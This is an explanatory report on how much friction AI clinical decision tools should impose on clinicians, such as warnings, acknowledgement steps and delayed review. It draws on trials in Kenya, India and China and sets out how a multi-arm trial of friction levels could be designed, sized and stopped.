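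ASHABot is a chatbot for ASHAs, community health workers in India who start with three to four weeks of training. It consults nurse-midwives only when it has no answer. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) followed 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives for 107 days. The chatbot had no answer to 264 clinical questions. It sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, and they agreed to 1,491.

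Each answer needed agreement from three nurse-midwives. Only 19 questions received an answer, after an average of about 59 hours, and by then the ASHAs had usually found one elsewhere. The nurse-midwives sent 38% of their replies before their working day began and were busiest at lunchtime, so they seem to have done much of the reviewing in their own time. They worried about the extra work and about being accountable for their answers.

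In the rule, later review moves c to someone whose minutes may be worth less at that moment, but it lowers r, because the patient may already have acted on the advice. A delay of two or three hours is fine for a question about next week's surgery but too long for a baby who needs oxygen. Later review therefore suits harms that develop slowly, such as those from a wrong dose of blood pressure medicine, and it needs a reviewer with paid time to do it.

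A network the size of Penda could probably spare a senior colleague to review the visits that clinicians leave in red. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, and about 64% are of the kinds the rollout study covered. If clinicians left 20% of those in red, spending two minutes on each would take a little over four hours a day. Reaching the patients would take longer, since most did not answer Penda's follow-up calls during the rollout.

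### Removing other work first

A clinic can also make time for checks by taking away other tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of this by Xinge Tao's team in two large hospitals in western China. The team randomly assigned 2,069 patients to three groups before they saw one of 111 specialists. One group used PreA, the history-taking chatbot, by themselves, one used it with help from staff, and one did not use it. PreA's report to the specialist included possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

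| Average minutes per patient | With PreA alone | Without PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 | 0 |
| Doctor's time reading the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| Doctor's total | 3.39 | 4.48 |

The doctor's total time per visit fell by 1.09 minutes, or about a quarter. That saving would offset a two-minute interruption in about half of visits. The reading time with PreA is an average that includes patients who had help from staff. Staff help made no clear difference to the consultation time, so the chatbot did not simply shift the work onto assistants.

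Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who did not take part, and waiting times were about the same. This comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that a busy hospital will fill any saved time with more patients, not necessarily with more careful care. That may be the best use of the time, but a manager who wants doctors to spend it on checks has to set it aside for that purpose.

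In the commentary *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) points out that patients took over some of the doctors' work, and that the trial did not test diagnostic accuracy or patient safety. Basu adds that shorter is not obviously better when a consultation lasts only four minutes. The extra work is a small burden for patients who would otherwise be sitting in a queue, but a larger one for those who struggle to use a phone. The missing safety data matter more, because a chatbot that leaves out a symptom could mislead the doctor at the start of every visit, and saving a minute would not make up for that.

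A registered trial in China should help to separate these effects. In *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) plan to compare ordinary intake with two AI versions, one of which also drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan. They will measure time, the number of patients seen and whether the reports distort doctors' decisions.

Some tools meant to remove work only replace it with other work. In the hospital study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the AI's draft for 58% of messages and wrote those replies faster, but they spent longer reading before they acted. Their total time in the inbox stayed about the same.

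Ren, Qu and Sun (2026), in *Human-centered digital ecosystem*, argue that hospitals should fix staffing and schedules first, then remove unnecessary tasks and duplicate data entry, and consider AI only for the burden that remains. This is an opinion article, but the order fits the rule. Ending a paper register shortens the queue and so lowers v, which can make a warning worthwhile that wasn't before, even though the interruption takes just as long. In a clinic whose staff still write everything twice, ending the register is probably the cheapest safety improvement available.

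### Relaxing checks when the clinic is busy

Software could switch off some interruptions when the waiting room fills up, since each minute saved matters most then. In the invented example, dropping a two-minute warning saves the equivalent of 2 minutes in the quiet clinic and 10 in the busy one.

Errors may also be more likely when clinics are crowded, which would be a reason to keep interruptions at those times. Ren and colleagues cite research that linked working 16 or more night shifts a month in emergency departments to a sixfold higher risk of self-reported errors, although that reflects tiredness more than crowding, and the study design cannot show cause. Time pressure also makes automation bias worse. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that AI Consult's effect on treatment failure varied with the time of day or between weekdays and weekends. But the trial had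 only 196 treatment failures, too few to rule out a difference, and the time of day is a poor measure of how many people are waiting.

If crowding led to more errors and raised the serious warning's q from 0.5 to 0.6, the warning would stay worthwhile until v reached 10.8 instead of 9. The minor warning would not be worth showing in the busy clinic even if it were always right, because its benefit would be 6 minutes, less than the 10 minutes lost by showing it. Under these assumptions, a clinic can drop minor interruptions during a rush without knowing exactly how many more errors staff make.

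The same reasoning breaks down in an extremely crowded clinic. A warning cannot be more than 100% likely to be right, but v has no upper limit, so a high enough v would make the rule switch off every warning, including the one about the infant's oxygen. That is a good reason to have a list of dangers that always interrupt. A v that high is also a sign that the clinic needs to sort patients by urgency or bring in another clinician, since no software setting can make up for a growing queue.

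If a clinic relaxes its checks, it should postpone the minor warnings rather than delete them. The software could count the people waiting and, when the queue is long, send these warnings to a remote reviewer or hold them for the clinician until the end of the shift. The screen should also show that the minor checks are off. Otherwise staff may assume that no yellow bell means all is well, as the British breast-screening readers seem to have done when the AI gave no prompt.

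### What stronger models change

Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, a model well behind those available in late 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark at one point in time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Newer models score far higher on examinations. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each correctly answered more than 99% of 660 US licensing-style questions, and that OpenEvidence's own model, Darwin, answered all of them correctly. OpenEvidence notes that the models worked alone in these tests, whereas clinicians use them as an aid.

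Examination scores are a poor guide to q in a particular clinic, partly because real consultations are harder than licensing questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that recommendations in the NOHARM benchmark could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found that postpartum depression made up 27% of the mental health conversations in a widely used benchmark and psychosis less than 1%, so a good average score could hide poor advice about psychosis.

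Local tests are more informative. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compares models with clinicians on Kenyan cases and concludes that leading models can work well in front-line African care. It also describes a study from Rwanda in which models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower when the cases were in Kinyarwanda.

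A better model affects two kinds of friction in opposite ways. When the AI warns that a clinician has made a mistake, q is the chance that the warning is correct. A model with fewer false alarms raises q, but q also depends on how often clinicians make mistakes, as these invented figures show. In every row, the model catches 80% of errors.

| | Visits with an error | False alarms in visits without an error | q |
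|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Better model | 20% | 3% | 0.87 |
| Older model, after clinicians improve | 10% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Better model, after clinicians improve | 10% | 3% | 0.75 |

If clinicians learn from the warnings and make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the remaining warnings will be false unless the model also improves. But a better model may interrupt more often, because it can find errors that the older one missed. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the Penda visits where GPT-4o's final treatment check showed a green tick, meaning no concerns.

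When friction is meant to make clinicians check the AI's advice, q is the chance that the advice is wrong, which falls as models improve. GPT-4o gave harmful advice in 7.8% of the Kenyan visits that physicians reviewed in 2024. With the serious warning's r and h, a check on that advice would be worth about 2.8 minutes per visit. If a newer model gave harmful advice in 1% of visits, the check would be worth about 22 seconds. In a quiet clinic, a commit-first step that takes a minute would be worth the time with the older model but not with the newer one. As models improve, designers should therefore expect to remove some checks on the AI while keeping the AI's checks on staff.

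More accurate models can also be slower, which is why Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models. OpenEvidence's fastest new model answers in under five seconds, while its more thorough ones take about 30 seconds and five minutes. A clinic could use a fast model during the visit and a slow one while the patient is at the laboratory, or for the remote reviewer afterwards. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda can easily swap in another model. But what counts as red depends on how the model interprets the examples in its instructions, so each swap could change how often staff have to stop, and Penda would need to test the thresholds again.

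## What evidence would show the right level of friction?

Most trials of AI tools compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't. These trials test the model, its pop-ups and any coaching together. They can't show whether one more confirmation step or one fewer would work better, because everyone who has the tool goes through the same steps. Both Penda studies have this limit. A finding of no benefit is also hard to interpret, because the tool may have presented useful advice in an unhelpful way (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*).

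In the invented example below, a clinic network tests four versions of one tool. Each version adds one step to the version above it.

| Version | Errors per 100 visits | Average visit | Extra minutes per error averted, against shadow mode | Extra minutes per error averted, against the version above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 35 | 11 minutes | n/a | n/a |
| Passive display | 30 | 12 minutes | 20 | 20 |
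| Adds acknowledgement | 28 | 12.5 minutes | 21 | 25 |
| Adds a commit-first step | 27.5 | 14 minutes | 40 | 300 |

A trial that compared only the last version with no tool would show that the tool took 40 minutes of staff time per error averted, which a manager might accept. It would not show that the quicker steps had produced nearly all the benefit, or that the commit-first step took five hours of staff time for each additional error averted.

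*Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) is a small usability study that compared showing a recommendation to prescribe a heart failure drug as a pop-up and as a sidebar notice. Each hospital clinician used both versions, in a randomly assigned order. The study was not meant to measure patients' health.

*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* had a larger sample but a weaker design. The software first ran an alert about sinus infections silently, then showed it as a pop-up. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and clinicians took a median of 7 seconds to acknowledge the alert. Supportive care for the same illness barely changed, so a general improvement in practice is a less likely explanation. But the study had no sidebar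 version of the alert, so it can't show whether the interruption was necessary.

### A trial with four versions of one tool

A better trial would randomly assign the clinicians in each clinic to the four versions in the table. Everyone would have the same model, instructions, thresholds, and amount of coaching.

- **Shadow mode:** the software logs its advice and shows nothing.
- **Passive display:** advice appears beside the notes, and clinicians can ignore it.
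- **Acknowledgement:** clinicians must also open and close each serious warning before they continue.
- **Commit-first:** clinicians must also record a diagnosis and a treatment plan before any advice appears.

A short list of dangers, such as very low oxygen in an infant, should trigger an immediate warning in all four groups. This would make the groups slightly more alike, but after the death in Penda's shadow-mode group, it would be hard to justify hiding such warnings for months.

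Randomly choosing a version for each visit would be simpler and need fewer clinicians, but clinicians carry habits from one patient to the next. Someone who has learned to close pop-ups on sight will handle the next one differently from someone who has never seen one. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomizing by visit gives biased results if exposure to the tool gradually increases automation bias or alert fatigue.

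Assigning clinicians instead of visits to study groups does not stop habits from spreading between colleagues. One Penda clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes among AI users had had "a ripple effect on non users". In the later trial, a configuration error also briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Both problems tend to make the groups look more similar.

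The network would also have to keep the same model throughout the trial, so the model would be out of date by the end. The findings about how staff respond to each step would probably stay useful longer, especially if the researchers also reported how often the model's advice was right.

### Why it has to run for months

*Efficiency of Clinical Decision Support Systems Improves with Experience* (Meulendijk, Spruit and colleagues, 2016) shows that review times measured in the first weeks can be misleading. Three Dutch teams of one physician and one pharmacist each used decision support software to review the medicines of 150 older patients. Early reviews took 20.4 minutes on average and late ones took 9.8. The trend held after the researchers adjusted for the number of diseases, medicines and recommendations in each case.

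A short trial would have recorded about twice the long-run review time. But the study did not measure whether the later reviews were as good as the earlier ones. The teams followed only 16% of the software's recommendations, rejected 31% and ignored the rest, so they may have become faster partly by skipping advice. Nearly half the logged time was spent matching each medicine to a disease by hand, which the developers later automated. Removing this incidental friction did not require removing a safety check.

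Clinicians may also later stop reading a pop-up that helped in its first month. A trial needs months of follow-up to detect this desensitisation, and workload data to detect the overload that Ancker and colleagues studied. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

They propose staggering when people gain and lose the tool. The same method can apply to a single step, as in this invented example.

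| Clinicians' experience of the step | Errors per 100 visits in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 30 |
| Got it for the first time in month six | 25 |
| Had it since month one | 27 |
| Had it since month one and lost it in month six | 28 |

The step's immediate effect is 5 fewer errors per 100 visits (30 minus 25). After six months, its overall effect is 3 fewer (30 minus 27), so the benefit shrank by 2 errors per 100 visits as clinicians got used to the step. Wang and Baiocchi call this change the habituation effect. Clinicians who had the step removed still make 2 fewer errors than those who never had it, which suggests they learned something from it. If they made more than 30 errors, the step would seem to have weakened their skills.

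The numbers cannot show why a benefit faded. Clinicians might have begun to accept everything or to ignore everything, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which.

The full design needs many clinicians, because each start and stop date needs its own group. A network the size of Penda could run a simpler one. Everyone would spend the first month in shadow mode to give each clinician a baseline. The groups would then use their versions for six months, and in a final month a random half of each group would return to shadow mode. Part of the original shadow-mode group could start using one of the versions in month seven, so that new users could be compared with people who were used to it.

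### Splitting the results by workload

A step may help at ten in the morning and do harm at six in the evening, so an average over the whole day could hide both effects. Splitting the results by the number of people waiting could mislead, because the trial itself would change that number. If the commit-first step lengthened queues, more visits with that step would count as busy, and the comparison would no longer be between similar visits.

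Counting the patients who arrived in the previous hour would be safer, since a clinician's software has little effect on arrivals. The researchers should choose the cut-off between quiet and busy before they see any results.

To detect a difference between busy and quiet hours as large as the step's average effect, the trial would also need about four times as many visits as it would to detect the average effect itself. If half the visits are in busy hours, the effect estimate for each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two estimates has twice the variance of either one.

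### What to measure

No single measure can show the right level of friction, and each of the obvious ones can improve while care gets worse.

| Measure | How it can mislead by itself | What to read beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that clinicians accept | Falls if they reject everything | Right advice that they reject |
| Right advice that clinicians reject | Falls if they accept everything | Wrong advice that they accept |
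| Share of overrides that reviewers consider justified | Rises if clinicians override only absurd warnings and give in to subtler mistakes | The total number of overrides, and a second reviewer's opinion |
| Visit length | A short visit may be efficient or careless, and notes written later may not count | Error rates, and typing time after the visit |
| Waiting time | Falls when patients give up and go home | Patients who leave unseen |
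| Patients who leave unseen | Some leave because they feel better, and clinics miss those who never register | Arrival records, and phone calls to those who left |
| Staff strain | Falls when staff stop reading warnings | Logs of what they opened and changed |
| Patient outcomes | Most patients recover whatever the clinician does, so serious mistakes can go unnoticed | Physicians' reviews of the care |

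The first two measures make most sense together, because a step that helps clinicians tell good advice from bad should widen the gap between how often they accept each.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers depend too much on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, or respond to a wrong diagnosis by ordering a test that turns out to be useful. Recording only whether they accepted or rejected the advice misses both responses. The paper recommends keeping these measures, but collecting them in realistic work and considering them alongside the clinician's wider goals.

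A later experiment by some of the same researchers supports them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians chose fluids and blood pressure drugs for difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of five experts had already scored every possible choice.

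In one experiment, physicians chose one of the best treatments in 47% of cases without advice and in 56% when the AI recommended a single treatment. Always following that recommendation would have led to one of the best treatments in only 32% of cases. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a similar but better treatment. Counting acceptances would classify these decisions as rejections, although the advice may have prompted some of them. The nine-point gain could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that acceptance counts are a flawed measure than that the tool works.

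The same experiment shows the risk of designing friction from first principles. Two other groups of physicians saw lists, one of options to consider and the other of options to avoid. The researchers expected these formats to make physicians reason more independently, but neither group clearly did better than physicians without advice. Those who saw the options to avoid made significantly worse decisions than those who saw the single recommendation.

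An AI's prediction can also prompt useful thinking when a clinician overrides it. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies and found that clinicians who disregarded an AI's prediction often went on to order more tests, ask a colleague or reconsider their judgement. Most of these tools were still in testing, and the review left out language models. The finding may also apply less to a clinic that has few tests and no colleague to ask. Still, a trial should record what clinicians do in the minutes after an override.

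Software can collect some of this evidence. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes time-stamped records of what each user opened and changed, which researchers can use to trace responses to alerts, though the data can be hard to retrieve and interpret. A log could show that a clinician reopened the vital signs page after closing a warning, but not whether the clinician listened to the child's chest again.

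Few researchers report measures of workflow, process or human response, such as override rates or time to action. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found verified measures of this kind in only 13 (4.7%) of 275 publications. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers drew much of their data from titles and abstracts and 169 of the publications were themselves reviews. But even if all 13 were among the other 106, they would make up only about 12% of that group.

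Researchers usually measure staff strain with a questionnaire. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics rated their mental workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Ratings were lower with the AI, particularly among junior clinicians. The nine senior clinicians averaged 38 with it and 44 without, a difference that could be due to chance. They also spent extra time verifying and criticising its output, so a low strain score does not mean a tool saves time.

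Managers and clinicians may disagree about which measure matters most. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. The people who received the alerts wanted them to change care and improve patients' health. A trial's organisers should agree with both groups on which measure matters most before the trial starts, or each side can pick the measure that suits it.

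Waiting time is the hardest measure to collect because clinicians in the same clinic share a queue. A second stage could switch whole clinics between the two most promising versions in random order, with several weeks on each.

### How many patients it would take

The number of patients needed depends mostly on how small a difference the trial has to detect. The standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

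patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, 80% power and a 5% two-sided test. The trial would then detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five, and would report a difference one time in 20 when there was none.

By the formula, detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8% requires 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) ÷ 0.002², or about 73,000 patients in each group. Detecting a fall in clinical errors from 30% to 27% requires 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.1971) ÷ 0.03², or about 3,550.

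The formula treats every visit as independent, but visits to the same clinician tend to resemble each other. The correction multiplies the number of visits by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of visits per clinician and ρ is the correlation between them. With 90 visits per clinician and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.78, which raises the number of visits from 3,550 to about 9,900.

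| Difference to detect | Patients per group, if visits were independent | Patients per group, allowing for clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical errors, 30% against 25% | 1,250 | 3,500 |
| Clinical errors, 30% against 27% | 3,550 | 9,900 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% against 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% against 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The failure rows use a multiplier of 1.5, which Agweyu and colleagues assumed when they planned the Kenyan trial. They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, an optimistic target for a tool that only gives advice. The total of 146,000 patients, in two groups of 73,000, is in line with the team's later estimate of more than 100,000 and close to the 139,000 that Bilal Mateen gave in an interview WEMU reprinted, although the estimates may rest on different assumptions.

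A comparison of friction levels would need even more patients, because the difference between two versions of a tool is probably smaller than the difference between having a tool and having none. Four groups of 73,000 would total 292,000 patients, before any allowance for clinicians, which is more than the number of visits of eligible types at Penda in a year.

The number of clinicians is an even tighter limit. Detecting the fall in errors from 30% to 27% takes about 110 clinicians per group at 90 visits each, or 440 for four groups. Reviewing more visits per clinician helps only up to a point, because one group may still do better simply because it happened to include better clinicians. With a correlation of 0.02, each group needs at least 71 clinicians, however many visits each one contributes. Penda has a little over 100. A trial with 25 per group could reliably detect only a fall from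 30% to about 25%.

The baseline month would improve on this because researchers could compare each clinician with their own earlier work. Several networks could also run the same trial and pool their results. But testing three pairs of neighbouring versions, with a stricter threshold to limit false positives, would increase the required sample size by about a third.

Disagreement among reviewers makes small differences even harder to detect. In Penda's rollout, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each reviewer caught 70% of real errors and wrongly marked 20% of sound decisions, their kappa would be 0.23, and a true fall in errors from 30% to 27% would look like a fall from 35% to 33.5%. Detecting that smaller difference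 would take about 15,700 visits per group instead of 3,550, so paying for a second reviewer, and a third to settle disagreements, could be better value than enrolling more patients.

Errors are the practical choice for a trial's main outcome, and treatment failure should be a safety check. This check would be weak because a trial with 10,000 patients per group could easily miss a rise in failures from 2.0% to 2.2%. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore not prove that a step was safe.

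### Planted errors belong in practice cases

Bad advice is too rare in real care for researchers to measure how often clinicians accept it. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial found only 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts among 1,000 red ones. To estimate the acceptance rate to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 96 bad alerts per version, so physicians would have to review about 2,300 red alerts for each version.

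Written practice cases with planted errors are quicker, but the errors have to be rare. People look at fewer objects in each image when targets are uncommon, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, so a test in which half the advice is wrong would make clinicians seem more vigilant than they are at work.

Spreading practice cases over the trial could solve this. Suppose each clinician does two a week for six months, and one in 13 contains harmful advice, as in the Kenyan review of 2024 visits. Each clinician would meet about four planted errors in 52 cases, and 25 clinicians would meet about 100 in total. The cases would take each clinician roughly 20 to 25 minutes a week, and the trial should pay for that time.

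Every group should do the same number of cases, because practice may change behaviour. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to a simulated screening task. Participants found more of the targets, but in one experiment their false alarms nearly tripled, so they were no better at telling targets from non-targets. Planted errors might likewise make clinicians more suspicious of good advice.

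Airports test screeners during live work, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. This gives screeners feedback and lets managers measure their performance. Screeners can sometimes tell that the images are artificial, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, but missing one endangers nobody because the weapon does not exist.

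Planting bad advice in a real consultation would be unethical because the researchers would expect some clinicians to follow it. In the 2024 review, harmful advice reached the final notes in 58% of cases. A correction may come too late if the patient has gone home with the wrong medicine, and the patient gains nothing from the risk. Practice cases can provide much of the same information without endangering patients.

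Two arrangements come closer to real work. Researchers could add invented records to the queue of a remote reviewer who checks notes after visits, as long as nobody could act on them. They could also send trained actors to clinics, if staff agreed in advance, and plant bad advice only in the actors' records. The actors would have to avoid injections and unnecessary tests. Their visits would take time that real patients needed, so they should be few and in quiet hours.

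### When to stop the trial

A confirmation step can harm patients by delaying treatment, even when the advice is good. The Philadelphia trial of warfarin alerts ended early because the alerts delayed treatment. Researchers should define a harmful delay before they start a study. For example, they could count any patient with a danger sign whose treatment began more than 15 minutes late because of a warning, a required entry or the queue.

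The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board, which reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and received reports of serious adverse events within 48 hours. The board could recommend a pause, but Agweyu and colleagues set no formal rules for stopping early for benefit, because the tool only advised clinicians. A friction trial should have formal rules for harm, since the steps it tests can themselves slow care. Its board could pause a version after any death or serious injury that reviewers trace to the step, and end it if harmful delays pass a limit the board set beforehand.

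A few weeks without a delay would be weak evidence that a new step doesn't delay treatment. The Philadelphia alert delayed treatment about once in every 50 alerts. A step that caused delays at the same rate would still have about a 5% chance of causing none in the first 150 alerts.

The board would also need data on everyone who came to the clinic. The Kenyan trial followed patients who had consented and seen a clinician, so its results would not include anyone who gave up waiting. Those people could be the ones a friction trial harms most. If the number who leave unseen rises above an agreed level, the clinic should switch to the passive version until the board has investigated.

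Shadow mode needs a stopping rule too. If clinicians who see the advice make clearly fewer serious errors, the network should give everyone at least the passive display and continue the trial with the other three groups.

### How to read the results

The most useful comparisons are between neighbouring versions, after the first month or two, and separately for quiet and busy hours.

| Result of adding a step | What it suggests |
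|---|---|
| Errors barely change, visits get longer and more patients leave unseen | Too much friction |
| Clinicians reject more right advice, and this does more harm than the wrong advice they now avoid | Too much friction, or a step that creates general suspicion |
| Serious errors fall for a few extra seconds per visit, even in busy hours | Too little friction before the step |
| Clinicians in the passive group seldom open good warnings, but follow them when they have to read them | Too little friction in the passive version |
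| Clinicians dismiss warnings within a second, or write "fever" as every diagnosis | The wrong kind of friction, because they can complete the step without thinking |
| Clinicians in every group miss the same planted errors | The wrong kind of friction, because they probably lack information that a pause cannot supply |
| Errors fall in quiet hours, but patients leave unseen in busy ones | The right level depends on workload |
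| Errors fall in the first month and return by the sixth | Clinicians have stopped responding to the step |
| Errors stay low after the step is gone | Clinicians have learned from it, so the network can relax it |

Some results will fit two rows. A one-second dismissal may mean a clinician didn't read the warning, or that they recognised a familiar one and had already dealt with it. In the sinus infection study, clinicians bypassed the alert only 58 times, but 47 of those cases ended in a prescription that was not the best one. If most quick dismissals had ended in good care, the alert would have needed changing.

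The trial would also supply some of the missing numbers in the decision rule for interruptions. The difference in errors between neighbouring versions gives the added chance that a step fixes a mistake, and the difference in visit length gives the minutes it adds. If clinicians respond less to their other warnings after a step appears, the drop is an estimate of the attention the step uses up. Estimating the harm from each error would still require physicians' judgement or a much larger study.

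A single network probably has too few clinicians to show a clear difference in errors between neighbouring versions. It could probably still measure how much time each version takes. If visit lengths vary as much as they did in the Kenyan trial, detecting a one-minute difference would take about 860 visits per group, though differences between clinicians would raise that number. If the network knows how much time a step adds but not whether it helps, the lighter version would be the sensible choice, except for the few dangers where a missed warning could kill someone.
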